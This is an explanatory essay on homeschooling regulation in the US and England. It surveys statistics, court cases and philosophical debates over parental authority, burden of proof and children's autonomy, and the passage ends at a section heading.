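# Homeschooling regulation and the limits of educational pluralism

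## What is homeschooling, and why is it the extreme case of educational choice?

Homeschooling is education directed by parents that replaces all or most school attendance. It is legal in every US state and throughout the United Kingdom, though governments differ widely in what they require of parents. British officials usually call it elective home education, to indicate that parents chose it.

Political philosophers approach homeschooling through educational pluralism, the view that a society should permit, and perhaps fund, schools that teach different world views. For example, a town could have a Catholic school, a Steiner school and a secular state school, and parents would choose among them. Homeschooling is the extreme case of parental choice because parents can choose the values, teach them and judge the result without anyone else's involvement. Much of the debate concerns whether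 a liberal state (one that protects individual freedom and does not impose one view of the good life) may require some outside check.

### Definition and range

Official statistics in the US and England define homeschooling slightly differently. *Parent and Family Involvement in Education* (Sempeles and Cui, 2024), a US government report, counts children aged 5 to 17 who receive instruction at home all or most of the time. It leaves out children who are enrolled at a school for more than 25 hours a week and those at home only because of a temporary illness. In England, the Department for Education's yearly statistical release, *Elective home education*, covers children whose parents chose to educate them at home instead of sending them to school full-time. The department separately classifies children whom the local authority teaches outside school, for instance because they are too ill to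 attend, and "children missing education", who have no school place and receive no suitable education elsewhere. A child who is taught nothing at home therefore does not count as home educated in England, though this may not be apparent until somebody checks.

Homeschooling practice varies widely. Some families buy a complete curriculum, with textbooks, lesson plans and tests, and work through it at set hours as a classroom would. Others practice unschooling, a term that the American educator John Holt popularized in the 1970s. An unschooled child follows no fixed syllabus. The parent supplies books, materials, answers and outings as the child's interests develop, so the child may learn arithmetic through cooking or train timetables, and at no particular age. The historian Christina de Bellaigue (2015), in *Home education 1750–1900*, treats home education as an umbrella term for this full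 range of practices. She also points out that people came to equate "education" with "schooling" only during the period she studies. England and Wales had nothing like a nationwide system of elementary schools until after 1870, yet literacy had reached about 60 percent by 1833.

Homeschooling is hard to separate from the rest of family life, even within a single day. In *Education, Schooling, and Children's Rights* (2012), Kunzman imagines two twelve-year-olds who both practice the piano, compare prices at the grocery store and talk politics over dinner. One goes to school, and for her these activities are simply family life. The other is homeschooled, and his mother records the same activities as fine arts, math and social studies. An official who wants to regulate the boy's schooling has to decide which of these activities are part of it.

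Homeschooling can also involve people outside the family. *Homeschooling Fast Facts*, by the Coalition for Responsible Home Education, a US group that campaigns for more oversight, includes part-time homeschooling, small "pods" of families and micro-schools in the term. Sempeles and Cui report that 48 percent of homeschooled students took at least one online course in 2022–23, and that 20 percent took all their courses online. According to the Home Education Futures Group's *Our Shared Interest* (2026), some 1,500 home-educating families use a science and technology center in the English town of Stevenage that industry and a further education partner run together. Parents direct all these arrangements, whereas the school is in charge when a child follows a public school's lessons online at home.

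### From the common school to the home

Forms of schooling can be ranked by how much the parents decide and how many people outside the family still see the child.

The common school is at one end of the range of educational choice. Nineteenth-century American reformers such as Horace Mann wanted one public school for all the children of a district, whatever their parents believed or earned. In this ideal, public officials set the curriculum, and inspectors or state examiners review the results. Children learn from teachers their parents did not select, alongside classmates from families unlike their own.

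Publicly funded diverse schools come next. The Netherlands funds religious and secular schools on equal terms, and England funds Anglican, Catholic, Jewish and Muslim schools as well as schools with no religious character. In these systems, parents can choose a school's outlook, and classmates are likely to come from more similar homes. The teachers are still professionals who answer to an employer, and because the state pays, it usually also inspects and tests.

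States regulate private schools less closely than public schools, and parts of the United States barely inspect them. But a private school has to satisfy more than one family, and its staff are not the child's relatives. A teacher who notices that a ten-year-old cannot read or has bruises can tell someone. Classmates also notice problems, and they expose the child to other families' opinions.

A homeschooled child may have no outside teacher, classmates or inspector. Many homeschooled children do see several other people every week, such as a doctor, a grandmother, a swimming coach or an online tutor, but their parents decide whether that happens. Where the law requires no notice (a duty to tell the authorities that a child is being homeschooled), officials may not know that the pupil exists. Homeschooling therefore differs in kind from private schooling. Homeschooling parents can keep control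 of both the teaching and the grading, which parents who choose even the strictest private school hand to somebody else.

Official records sometimes do not distinguish homeschooling from private schooling. *Homeschoolers* (Lines, 1999), a paper for the US Department of Education, described how the Home School Legal Defense Association (HSLDA), which supports Christian homeschooling families, encouraged its members in California to file as private schools. People who worked with the state's data generally assumed that a "private school" with fewer than five children was a homeschooling household.

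### What the US courts have decided

American law on these questions rests on a few cases, none of which directly concerned homeschooling. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Lutheran school teacher who had taught a child to read German, which state law forbade for younger pupils. The Court held that the Constitution protects the freedom to "establish a home and bring up children", but added that a state may compel attendance at some school and make reasonable regulations for all schools. Two years later, in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, the Court struck down an Oregon law that would have forced nearly all children into public schools. Homeschooling advocates often quote the opinion's remark that "the child is not the mere creature of the state". The opinion also left intact the state's power over schools, "to inspect, supervise and examine them,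 their teachers and pupils", a passage advocates quote less often.

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) went further for Amish parents. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three Amish fathers took their children out after eighth grade because they believed high school would draw the children away from their faith and their community's farming life, and a local court fined each father five dollars. The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. It relied heavily on the long record of the Amish as a self-supporting community that trained its own young people, and it suggested that few other groups could show the same. It also reaffirmed that states may impose reasonable regulations on basic education.

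In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), a group of Christian families in Tennessee objected to the stories in their public schools' reading books and asked that their children be excused from them. The trial judge agreed, and would have let the children leave the room for reading and learn it at home. A federal appeals court reversed the decision, reasoning that reading about an idea does not compel anyone to profess it. That reasoning lost much of its force in 2025, when the Supreme Court relied on *Yoder* in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* to let religious parents in Maryland withdraw their children from lessons that used certain storybooks.

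The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on homeschooling, and how it would rule is uncertain. Kunzman finds that most legal scholars see a right to raise one's children and to choose their form of schooling, but no specific constitutional right to homeschool, and that lower courts have, with few exceptions, agreed. The Court remarked in *Meyer* that education is in practice "only possible in schools conducted by especially qualified persons", so the judges who wrote the founding opinions on parental rights were not thinking of homeschooling. Their compromise leaves upbringing to parents and lets the state regulate schools, which works smoothly only when upbringing and schooling happen in different places. According to Kunzman, if the Court decided that homeschooling cannot be separated from upbringing, homeschooling would arguably fall under the parents' fundamental right and escape regulation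 altogether.

### Reich's choice of test case

For decades, philosophers of education argued about parental authority mainly through two court cases, *Yoder* and *Mozert*. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, complained that these cases attract theorists "to an unfortunate and disproportionately high degree". Homeschooling, he wrote, "throws these questions into the sharpest relief", and his book *Bridging Liberalism and Multiculturalism in America* (2002) discusses it at length. *Rethinking the Boundaries and Burdens of Parental Authority over Education* (Glanzer, 2008) describes that discussion in detail, then attacks its conclusions.

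His reason is how much control homeschooling parents ask for. The Amish children had already spent eight years at school, and their fathers wanted them exempted from about two more. The Tennessee children would have stayed in public school for every subject except reading. In both disputes, a judge could assume that teachers had already seen the child or would continue to, and could consider only the part of the schooling in dispute. Homeschooling parents can control the whole educational environment from the start. A theory of parental authority that can handle a two-year exemption may offer no guidance on control this extensive.

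Reich's second reason was the number of children homeschooled. Even on a cautious estimate of 1.3 million around 2000, almost twice as many children learned at home as attended conservative Christian schools, which had 737,000 pupils in 1998. Glanzer accepts Reich's premise that parents, children and the state each have an interest in education, but objects mainly to his demand that parents prove their home teaching adequate. He agrees with Reich's choice of test case and calls the court cases "odd outliers".

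The argument is persuasive about control, but *Yoder* involved a degree of isolation that homeschooling often lacks. The Amish fathers spoke for a whole community set apart from its surroundings, in which a fourteen-year-old who left school would meet few other ways of living. Many homeschooled children, by contrast, live among neighbors who think differently from their parents.

Many homeschooling parents in the United States resemble the ones in the philosophical literature, who aim to pass on a particular set of values. Sempeles and Cui found that 75 percent of homeschooled children had parents who cited moral instruction as one of their reasons, and 53 percent had parents who cited religious instruction, although concern about the school environment, such as drugs, safety or bad company, was more common at 83 percent. English records show a different pattern. Local authorities there record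 one main reason for each child, and in the Department for Education's figures for autumn 2025, mental health was the most common at 16 percent, while philosophy or preference accounted for 12 percent and religion for 1 percent. No reason was recorded for nearly three in ten children. Lucas's *Ballooning numbers of home-educated children have EHCPs* (2026) analyzed data from 82 English councils and found that the number of home-educated children with a formal plan for special educational needs had risen by 23 percent in a year, compared with 8 percent for home-educated children overall. Some of these parents probably turned to home education because school was going badly for their child, not because they wanted to control what the child believes. Rules written for parents who do want that control will also apply to them.

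### Numbers

The latest official US estimate is that 3.4 percent of children aged 5 to 17, or about 1,765,000, were homeschooled in the 2022–23 school year. The share learning at home was 5.2 percent if it includes children who attended public or private schools entirely online.

Homeschooling has grown enormously since the 1970s. Lines cites an estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 US children for the late 1970s and early 1980s, and her own figures are 250,000 to 350,000 for 1990–91 and 700,000 to 750,000 for 1995–96. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Homeschooling in the United States* reports 850,000 in 1999, or 1.7 percent of students. Methods changed over the period, and the early numbers are little better than informed guesses, but the increase is too large for any plausible correction to eliminate.

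The recent trend is less clear. *The Changing Face of American Homeschool* (2024) uses 25 years of federal surveys and puts the number of homeschooled children in 2022–23 at roughly the 2011–12 level. The Pew Research Center's *A look at homeschooling in the U.S.* likewise describes 3.4 percent as "roughly on par" with the 2.8 percent of 2018–19. A different federal survey, which the Census Bureau began during the pandemic, suggests a bigger increase. Education Next's *New U.S. Census Bureau Data Confirm Growth in Homeschooling Amid Pandemic* uses that survey to report that nearly 6 percent of school-aged children were homeschooled in 2022–23, while 10 percent attended private schools and 84 percent attended public schools. State records suggest that growth has continued since. Angela Watson of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Tuccille (2025), calculated an average increase of 5.4 percent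 in 2024–25, compared with about 2 percent a year before the pandemic.

In England, the Department for Education counted 126,000 home-educated children on its census day in autumn 2025, or 1.5 percent of the age group, up from 111,700 a year earlier. Many children move in and out of home education, and 175,900 were home-educated for at least part of the 2024–25 school year. The department warns that some of the increase reflects better reporting, since data collection became mandatory only in autumn 2024. De Bellaigue reports a rise in the United Kingdom from about 20 families in 1977 to 80,000 families in 2009, but the later figure, which comes from a government review, more likely refers to children.

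These counts include only the people someone managed to find. Lines noted that many American families filed no papers even where the law required them to, and that New York State's records for 1995–96 showed only 275 homeschooled children in New York City. One homeschooling leader called that number "ridiculous", and a state official agreed that it was much too low. In England, the minister Baroness Smith of Malvern acknowledged in a written answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Children* (2026), that parents have no general legal duty to inform the authorities.

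### Forms of regulation

From the lightest to the most severe, a government can choose among these forms of regulation:

- None: parents need not tell anyone.
- Notice: parents must tell the authorities that they are homeschooling a child.
- Required subjects: parents must teach certain things, such as reading, mathematics or civics.
- Assessment: a test, portfolio or evaluation must show what the child has learned.
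- Prior permission: parents may not begin until an authority has agreed.
- Prohibition: children must attend school, though a presumptive ban makes exceptions for parents who show good reason.

The order is approximate, and governments combine the forms. According to an HSLDA count reported by Inter Press Service, eleven US states require no notice when a family withdraws a child from school. England plans a register of children not in school. It also plans to require council permission for some groups of children, as Schools Week's *Mental health and school dissatisfaction driving more children into home education* describes. Neither measure is in force yet.

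The forms of regulation also differ in how much outside oversight they restore. Notice gives an official only a name and an address. A list of required subjects limits what parents may leave out, but without assessment no outsider finds out whether they taught those subjects. Assessment is the lightest form that requires someone other than the parents to look at what the child can do, and even then the assessor may see only a portfolio sent by mail.

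## Who has authority over a child's education, and who must prove that home teaching is adequate?

A government needs a reason to demand anything of homeschooling parents before it decides whether to require notice, require tests or ban homeschooling. Philosophers usually look for that reason in the interests that different people have in a child's education. They disagree about whose interest comes first and who has to prove what when the interests conflict.

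### The interests of parents, state and child

In Glanzer's summary of his book, Reich attributes two interests to parents. One is an interest in their own lives, because raising children is part of what gives many adults' lives meaning and parents want to share their beliefs with their children. The other is an interest in their children's welfare, which parents are usually best placed to look after.

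Reich thinks concern for children's welfare supports less control over schooling than it seems to. People disagree about what a child's "best interests" are because the phrase depends on a view of the good life. A devout father and a secular official may both want the best for a girl but want incompatible things for her. The disagreement mostly disappears if "best interests" covers only needs that everyone recognizes, such as food, shelter and affection, but a duty to meet those needs doesn't give anyone authority over her education. Reich concludes that we must either stop appealing to best interests or let the state and the child help define them.

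The state wants children to receive a civic education and to become adults who can function independently. Independence requires baseline competencies, such as reading a street sign or filling out a job application. Reich also includes the far more controversial idea of minimalist autonomy, which means being able to examine one's own commitments critically and having real alternatives to them.

The child has her own interest in becoming independent. It overlaps with the state's, but Reich counts it separately because either the state or her parents might prefer her to be compliant. Legal arguments about schooling have traditionally weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the child's. Reich wants courts to listen to the child where appropriate.

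Reich then argues that neither parents, the state, nor the child may hold sole authority. If parents held it, they could leave a child illiterate, and nobody would have standing to object. A state could train children to serve the government, and a six-year-old could refuse to learn arithmetic. In Reich's view, parents' authority ends where using it prevents the child from becoming an independent adult. In his reply to Glanzer, *On Regulating Homeschooling* (2008), he adds that even a democratic majority may not give parents all the authority.

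This argument excludes only extreme positions. Reich accuses HSLDA, the homeschooling association, of effectively holding one of them, but HSLDA's *No, Homeschoolers Don't Assert an Absolute Right* is more moderate. It relies on *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), in which the Supreme Court presumed that natural affection leads parents to act in their children's best interests, and it accepts that evidence can rebut the presumption. If that is HSLDA's position, the remaining disagreement is about how strong the presumption should be and who must gather the evidence.

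### Theories that put parents first

In *Hey, Christians, Leave Your Kids Alone!* (1999), the law professor Stephen Gilles defends a strong presumption in favor of parents against James Dwyer, a legal scholar who wanted to abolish parental rights. Dwyer argued that nobody is entitled to use another person to advance his own interests, and that parental rights permit this. Under Dwyer's proposal, parents would keep a limited privilege to raise their children. In a conflict with the state, a judge would decide what served the child's worldly interests, without giving the parents' opinion any special weight.

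Gilles replies that Dwyer misdescribes parental rights, which authorize parents to decide what is best for the child, not to treat her as they like. Under his "liberal parentalism", the state defers to parents unless their view of the child's interests is plainly unreasonable, even when officials reasonably disagree. He argues that parents generally know their children better than officials do and care more about them, which Dwyer does not dispute. *How mom and dad can fight Big Brother*, an article in the Christian magazine Reformed Perspective, quotes Gilles's further point that adults will govern children under any system, so the only choice is which adults. A judge who meets a child briefly and will never have to live with the decision seems poorly suited to that role.

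This argument is strongest on questions that depend on knowing the particular child, such as whether a shy boy would cope in a class of thirty. It is weaker on whether he can read, because a stranger can find that out by listening to him read for ten minutes. A parent can also know and love a child without knowing how to teach reading. Gilles himself limits deference to parents. In a passage that Reformed Perspective quotes, he counts preventing a child from learning to read, write and calculate as harm, alongside starving her, and says that the state may then intervene.

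Gilles mostly argues that children do better when parents decide. The philosopher Melissa Moschella argues that parents would have authority even apart from such results. In *The Pre-Political Origins of Parental Rights* (2025), she calls parental authority "pre-political," meaning that it does not come from the state and takes priority over the state's authority, not that families existed before governments did.

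Her argument starts from the premise that we owe more to people the closer they are to us and the more they depend on us personally. A newborn's closest relationship is with her biological parents, and she needs their love, a firm commitment to her well-being that nobody else can supply in their place. The parents can show that love only by raising her themselves, unless there are strong reasons, for the child's own sake, to let others raise her. Raising a young child means making decisions for her, so the parents have authority to make those decisions, including controversial ones.

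Moschella compares the family to a sovereign country. Other countries may think a government could serve its citizens better, but they should not use force against it unless it commits grave abuses or threatens its neighbors. Likewise, the state should leave fit parents alone unless they abuse or neglect the child or seriously endanger public order.

Readers who think an adoptive family can give a child everything she needs will resist the claim about biological parents. The argument may survive without that claim, since adoptive parents also take on heavy obligations, and Moschella gives them the same authority once the adoption is complete. The step from authority to a right is more doubtful. *Parents' Rights and Educational Provision* objects that legitimate parental authority is not the same as a right. A parent may hold discretion purely for the child's benefit, as a trustee does, and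 others may still check how the parent uses it. Because Moschella derives the authority from a duty to the child, it is hard to see why nobody may ask whether the parents have fulfilled that duty.

She accepts that a state could justify periodic examinations in reading, writing, mathematics and basic civics if they were necessary and effective, but she doubts that they are and suspects that they may do more harm than good. Under her theory, a state may test children only if it has a good reason and uses relatively unintrusive means.

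### Gutmann's division of authority

In *Democratic Education* (1987), the political theorist Amy Gutmann divides authority over children's education among parents, citizens and professional educators, and rejects any one group's claim to exclusive authority. Parents educate their children at home and within their communities, citizens act through elected bodies such as legislatures and school boards, and teachers use their professional judgment.

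Howell (2005), in *Parental Duty and the Shape of the Future*, explains that Gutmann sees education as "conscious social reproduction", the deliberate choice of what a society passes on to its next generation. Her argument starts from the fact that citizens disagree about what is worth passing on. In a democracy they are all entitled to influence the choice, and no one may skip this process by claiming to have the right answer. The university lecture notes *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education* explain that even an objectively correct ideal of education does not automatically become public policy, because other citizens hold different ideals. But majorities may not repress the discussion of competing ways of life or exclude some children from education.

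If Gutmann is right, unregulated homeschooling leaves out two of the groups that should share authority. Parents may hire a tutor or follow a public syllabus, but they are not required to.

Howell, who defends homeschooling, argues that people can support democracy and still think families should decide what their children learn, much as they decide many other things. He adds that an equal say is fair when people have similar stakes in the outcome, but most parents care intensely about their child's future, while a stranger may hardly think about it. Howell would give families primary responsibility, with support from churches, libraries and soccer leagues.

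Unequal stakes are a good reason to give parents a larger say than strangers, particularly over religion and daily life, but not the only say, since other people will also have to live and work with the adult the child becomes. Howell's best point is that if parents have a moral duty to educate their children, a state that overrides them stops them from doing what they believe they must, which is more serious than frustrating a preference. But parents can also fail to carry out that duty.

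### Public responsibility for every child

Randall Curren, a philosopher of education, and J. C. Blokhuis, his former student, start from the opposite position to Moschella's. They rely on *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), the common-law doctrine that makes the state the ultimate guardian of people who cannot look after themselves. Blokhuis (2010), in *Whose custody is it, anyway?*, describes parents as trustees. Trustees must put the other person's interests before their own, and the state supervises them. Lord Redesdale had already made this comparison in *Wellesley v. Wellesley* (1828), an English case about a philandering father who claimed an absolute right to his children, when he called the care of children the most sacred of all trusts.

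According to Blokhuis, the state has a duty to a child even when her parents have not failed her. For instance, the law forbids all adults, including responsible parents, to give alcohol to minors. Compulsory schooling likewise applies to everyone, and obliges parents to share custody with teachers for part of the day. The alcohol example shows that the state may restrict parents who have done nothing wrong, but not that it may require them to report on themselves, because parents do not have to file a yearly statement that their child has not been drinking.

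Curren and Blokhuis (2011) argue in *The Prima Facie Case against Homeschooling* that all children are entitled to equal public protection of their educational interests, whatever kind of school they attend. They add that secondary-school subjects require expertise, so nobody should presume that an ordinary citizen can teach them. In their view, anyone who wants to teach a subject such as chemistry, including a parent at home, should first demonstrate the ability to teach it.

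A "prima facie" case holds at first sight, but facts can defeat it. Curren and Blokhuis acknowledge that many public schools are poor and that heavy testing has damaged teaching, so they favor reviewing each child's situation. A child might attend school for the subjects her parents cannot teach and learn the rest at home, and full homeschooling might be best where the local school is dangerous. Parents who homeschool would still have to register, follow curriculum requirements and accept home visits and periodic assessment.

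Curren and Blokhuis write that parents rarely challenged compulsory schooling laws. In a review for the International Center for Home Education Research (ICHER), the historian Milton Gaither replies that parents did so frequently, and that from the 1870s to the 1890s the courts consistently confirmed their authority over schooling. In *People v. Turner* (1870), the Illinois Supreme Court required clear proof of gross misconduct or almost total unfitness before the state could limit a parent's rights. When judges later upheld compulsory schooling, they relied mainly on the "police power", a state's general power to protect public welfare, and only one state court relied on *parens patriae*. These facts weaken the claim that the doctrine reflects an old American consensus, but a moral duty toward children could exist even if nineteenth-century judges did not recognize it.

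In a further post for ICHER, Gaither argues that Curren and Blokhuis have reversed the burden of proof. He points out that even under *parens patriae*, parents do not have to prove in advance that they will feed their children. He also doubts that officials could judge competence, because education researchers do not agree on what makes a good teacher or how to measure it, and many certified teachers would fail Curren and Blokhuis's standard. This is a serious objection to licensing parents as teachers, but it has less force against checking what a child has learned, and Gaither would accept a simple occasional test.

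### The exchange between Glanzer and Reich

Glanzer's 2008 article and Reich's reply appeared in the same issue of *Educational Theory*. Glanzer and Reich agree that each of the three interests has limits and that autonomy is a worthy aim, but they disagree about who bears the burden of proof.

In his book, Reich argued that parents should have to prove to officials that their homeschooling arrangements meet educational standards. If the law instead presumed that home teaching was satisfactory, he reasoned, the state could prove otherwise only by difficult and intrusive means.

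Glanzer replies that this reasoning would justify far too much, because the state would also have to intrude to find out whether parents feed and love their children. Nobody asks parents for monthly reports on meals and affection. Child welfare law presumes that parents are adequate and makes the state prove abuse or neglect. Glanzer argues that a neighbor who accuses a parent of depriving a child of education should likewise bring proof that meets tests the community accepts. Homeschooling advocates still use the comparison. DeAngelis (2026) asks readers to imagine officials inspecting the food on every family's dinner table each week in case some parents are not feeding their children.

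Glanzer argues that the state could regulate homeschooling in general only if it proved that most homeschoolers fail to meet children's educational interests, that a particular method or curriculum serves those interests best, or that public schools serve them better. He finds no such proof in Reich's book, where Reich concedes that homeschooled children often do well. Glanzer agrees that the state may act when it has evidence that a particular child is not acquiring basic skills, and he considers illiteracy a greater threat to children than a narrow upbringing. But he would not let the state test every homeschooled child to find that evidence. He thinks public schools must test their pupils mainly because taxpayers fund the schools, so homeschooled children should face the same tests only if they use publicly funded classes or activities.

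A state must show abuse or neglect before it can intervene in the rest of family life. Reich rejects the comparison between homeschooling and child welfare because he thinks teaching is a different task from parenting. His legal evidence is that *Pierce* and *Yoder* left states the power to regulate, and neither decision requires them to prove first that the parents did anything wrong.

Reich considers his moral argument more fundamental. Society leaves upbringing to parents because they have a duty of care toward the child and because families need intimacy, but it makes education compulsory because the state needs capable citizens and the child needs to become independent. The privacy that protects a parent therefore does not automatically protect her when she acts as her child's teacher. Reich concludes that providing a child's formal education is a privilege, subject to regulation, rather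 than a right. Parents who are asked to show that they can provide it are therefore not being presumed guilty, any more than a restaurant owner whose kitchen has to pass an inspection.

He also argues that registration and basic tests would supply evidence that is now missing. Nobody has good evidence that homeschooled children do better or worse than others, partly because some states do not know which children are homeschooled and partly because the families in existing studies volunteered. This is a strong answer to Glanzer, whose rule would require the state to justify testing with information it could hardly obtain without testing. Glanzer's threshold is also high. If one homeschooled child in twenty could not read, most would be doing fine, but the state would still have a good reason to find the children who could not.

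Glanzer's argument about taxpayers is weak too. *Pierce* affirmed the state's power to inspect private schools, which parents pay for, so public money cannot be the only ground for oversight. Glanzer also asks for standards on which the community agrees, but a footnote in his article cites a 1999 poll in which 92 percent of respondents said that homeschoolers should take the same state and national tests as public school students. That majority could be wrong about whether the tests are necessary, but its size makes it hard to argue that they are a standard from outside the community.

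Reich's position also has a gap. Even if the state may regulate teaching, that does not mean parents must prove themselves adequate before they begin. The state could require a test and still presume that parents are competent until their child fails it. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the judge, and applying that distinction here narrows the dispute. Parents could be required to produce some evidence of what their child has learned, while officials would have to prove that her learning was inadequate before ordering her to school.

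### A ten-year-old who cannot read

A ten-year-old girl might be unable to read even though her parents love her, cook with her, take her hiking and read to her every night. They may have kept her at home because they believe that children learn to read when they are ready.

Under Glanzer's rule, officials may never hear of a child who cannot read. They would find out only if somebody told them, such as a worried grandmother or a doctor, or if she joined a publicly funded class and had to take its tests. That could happen when she was seven, or not until she was fifteen. Child welfare law relies on people outside the family to notice that something is wrong, and a hungry or bruised child may show it. But an illiterate ten-year-old who is cheerful and well fed does not look neglected, and a relative who hears her recite a favorite story from memory might think she is reading it.

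Once officials have the evidence, both Glanzer and Gilles would let them intervene. Nobody in this debate defends leaving the girl illiterate. The presumption in *Parham* rests largely on parents' affection, which does not help these parents because they love the girl but have misjudged how she will learn.

Under Reich's rule, officials would notice her much earlier. Suppose her parents register her at six and yearly tests start at seven. Their initial plan might look excellent, but it would not show whether she was learning. The first test would show that she could not read, but Reich would have the state compel school attendance only after a child repeatedly fails to make progress, so officials might act when she was eight or nine. They still would not know why she could not read. She might have dyslexia, and some pupils in ordinary schools also reach ten unable to read. Or she might be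 a late starter who would have learned to read at eleven, in which case the state would have overridden her parents needlessly.

Under the rule that Curren and Blokhuis propose, an official would first assess whether the parents were competent to teach, and would later visit the home and interview the girl alone. A good interviewer who brought a book would discover the problem at the first visit. The drawback is that every competent family would have to accept the visits too.

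Courts have dealt with families much like this one. Blokhuis describes a 1986 New York case in which the parents of a ten-year-old boy admitted that their home program did not meet the state's requirements. The judge found that they "did not have the faintest idea" how to provide an education equivalent to a school's, and placed them under the supervision of the Department of Social Services. In Ontario in 2007, child welfare officials began neglect proceedings after discovering that only two of a couple's four school-aged children could read. The parents argued that child welfare law did not apply to homeschooling, but the judge disagreed and let the case continue.

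The Ontario case shows that Glanzer's approach can work, but that it can work late, since two children had reached school age without learning to read before anyone acted. Informing the authorities also doesn't guarantee that a child will be taught. Blokhuis describes a 1970 New York case about a fifteen-year-old boy with a disfiguring illness, whom the state had exempted from compulsory schooling. He was not intellectually impaired, but he had not attended school for six years and was virtually illiterate. Officials knew he was out of school, but evidently nobody had made sure he was learning.

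### Where schooling ends and upbringing begins

Reich's reply depends on a distinction between teaching and parenting. Kunzman, who spent eight years researching homeschooling families, thinks the distinction is worth keeping but hard to draw at home, as his example of two piano-playing twelve-year-olds illustrates. He calls the whole of a child's learning "Life as Education", of which formal schooling is only a part.

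A homeschooling mother who reads a recipe aloud and asks her daughter to measure the flour is both cooking dinner and giving a lesson. Reich would let the state supervise her teaching but not her parenting, which is difficult when she is doing both at once. Rules about content have the same problem. Under *Pierce*, a state may forbid schools to teach anything plainly harmful to public welfare. Kunzman points out that this power does not extend to ordinary child rearing, so a homeschooling father could submit an approved curriculum and still work racial supremacy into the lessons.

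His solution is to look at results. If officials require a log of activities, they have to decide whether measuring flour counts as mathematics, and the log won't show what the child learned. A basic skills test avoids this problem because it shows whether she can read, regardless of who taught her, when or how. Reich's distinction can then explain why the state may check whether a child can read at all, and officials don't have to apply it to every hour of a family's day.

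Some homeschoolers would prefer the law to treat all home teaching as parenting. The state would then need evidence of neglect before it could act, as Glanzer proposes. Kunzman warns that if public opinion and the courts someday favor more state control over education, that control could extend to upbringing as well, because the law would no longer separate the two. He thinks parents may protect their privacy better by accepting modest regulation of schooling and keeping the rest of family life off limits.

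No American court has yet ruled as the warning predicts, but the Ontario case suggests what such a ruling would involve. The judge treated the failure to teach reading as a possible child protection matter, so the parents had to answer a charge of neglect. Under a school law like the one Reich proposes, a girl who repeatedly failed a reading test would have to go to school, and no court would need to decide whether her parents had neglected her. Glanzer's rule would spare most families any contact with officials, but the few whose children could not read might have to deal with social workers instead of teachers.

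## Does a child's future independence justify requirements on what is taught?

Glanzer, Gilles and Reich all accept that the state may step in when a homeschooled child cannot read. A girl who reads well but has encountered only her parents' view of life is a harder case. Reich would require her parents to use a curriculum that engages her with other values and beliefs, because as an adult she will have to decide for herself how to live.

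### The right to an open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave this idea its best-known form in a 1980 essay, "The Child's Right to an Open Future". *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a later paper on the essay, explains that Feinberg divided the rights specific to children into two kinds. Dependency rights are claims to food, shelter, care and protection. "Rights-in-trust" are freedoms that a child cannot use yet and that others must save for her until she grows up. For example, a baby cannot walk, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to walk.

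Education can close off a future in the same way. Parents who prepare a child for only one kind of life choose for her before she is old enough to object. Feinberg thought the state should keep outside influences open to her and make sure that accredited schools acquaint every child with many ways of living. He did not want officials to choose a better life for her either.

It is hard to say how open a child's future has to be. Every upbringing rules things out, since a child who practices the violin for four hours a day will probably not become a gymnast. Nobody can simply count the remaining options either, because deciding whether "farmer" and "farmer in another county" are one option or two already requires a view of what matters in a life. The philosopher Claudia Mills made this objection in 2003. Joseph Millum, in *No right to an open future*, goes further, finding no compelling argument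 for a distinctive right to an open future. He thinks any justified claim made in its name can rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. If he is right, invoking the right adds nothing, and a defender of curriculum requirements has to identify the particular interest they protect.

### Minimalist autonomy and the argument for requirements

Reich proposes minimalist autonomy, which he defines as the ability "to reflect independently and critically upon basic commitments, values, desires, and beliefs", together with "a range of meaningful life options from which to choose". Both parts are necessary. A young man who obeys his parents' religious exhortations without a thought lacks independent reflection. A young woman who has often wondered about becoming a doctor does reflect, but her options are limited because her parents taught her no science.

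Reich calls this kind of autonomy minimalist because it does not require people to invent their own values. A devout Catholic can have it, and so can someone who never leaves the village where she was born, as long as nobody compelled them to live that way and they could reconsider if that way of life no longer seemed worthwhile. Reich thinks children need this ability to gain self-respect and avoid becoming servile. He also thinks a liberal society needs it, because people's consent means little if they could not have withheld it.

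His case for regulating what homeschooling parents teach can be set out in four steps:

1. Children have an interest in becoming autonomous that is weighty enough for the state to protect.
2. To become autonomous, a child needs sustained engagement with values and beliefs other than her parents'.
3. Some homeschooling parents will not provide that engagement.
4. The state may therefore require it.

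### Is autonomy something every child needs?

Anders Schinkel, in *Compulsory Autonomy-Promoting Education* (2010), reviewed liberal philosophers' arguments for requiring all schools, public and private, to educate children for autonomy. Some philosophers appeal to the good of society, some to the good of the individual, and some to the value of autonomy in itself. Schinkel concluded that none of their arguments justifies compulsion.

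Schinkel deals only briefly with the good of society. He argues that if liberal democracy depended on citizens who examine their deepest beliefs, it should have collapsed already, because few citizens do. Meira Levinson and Eamonn Callan, two philosophers of education, argue that a government is legitimate only if autonomous citizens consent to it. Schinkel replies that, on this theory, a state whose citizens are not yet autonomous would not be legitimate, so it would have no authority to make them autonomous.

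The individual's own good matters more for Reich's first step. The philosopher John White holds that nobody in a modern society can flourish without autonomy, however they define flourishing. Schinkel counters that many people who have never questioned their basic values are healthy, loved and happy in their work. He also suspects that the argument is not driven by concern for children's flourishing. He notes that a bad diet shortens many children's lives, yet no philosopher in this debate calls for compulsory healthy eating at home.

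A more modest claim is that autonomy usually helps people live well. Schinkel doubts that merely improving a child's life could justify overriding parents, and adds that constant self-examination can lead to uncertainty and depression. As for autonomy's value in itself, Callan admits he could not show that lives without it lack anything of distinctive value. Reasonable people disagree about this, and Schinkel thinks a liberal state should not decide the question for them.

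Schinkel wants a case for compulsion so strong that it would allow no exceptions, and compulsory history lessons would probably fail that test too. He could answer that history lessons do not usually require a family to hold less firmly to what it considers sacred. But his criticism also depends on how much autonomy the philosophers demand. Ian MacMullen, for instance, defines autonomy to include a commitment to keep reflecting critically on one's ethical beliefs. Schinkel thinks of it as self-control, which most adults have to some degree, and he allows that a less demanding conception might justify compulsion.

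### The crisis of faith

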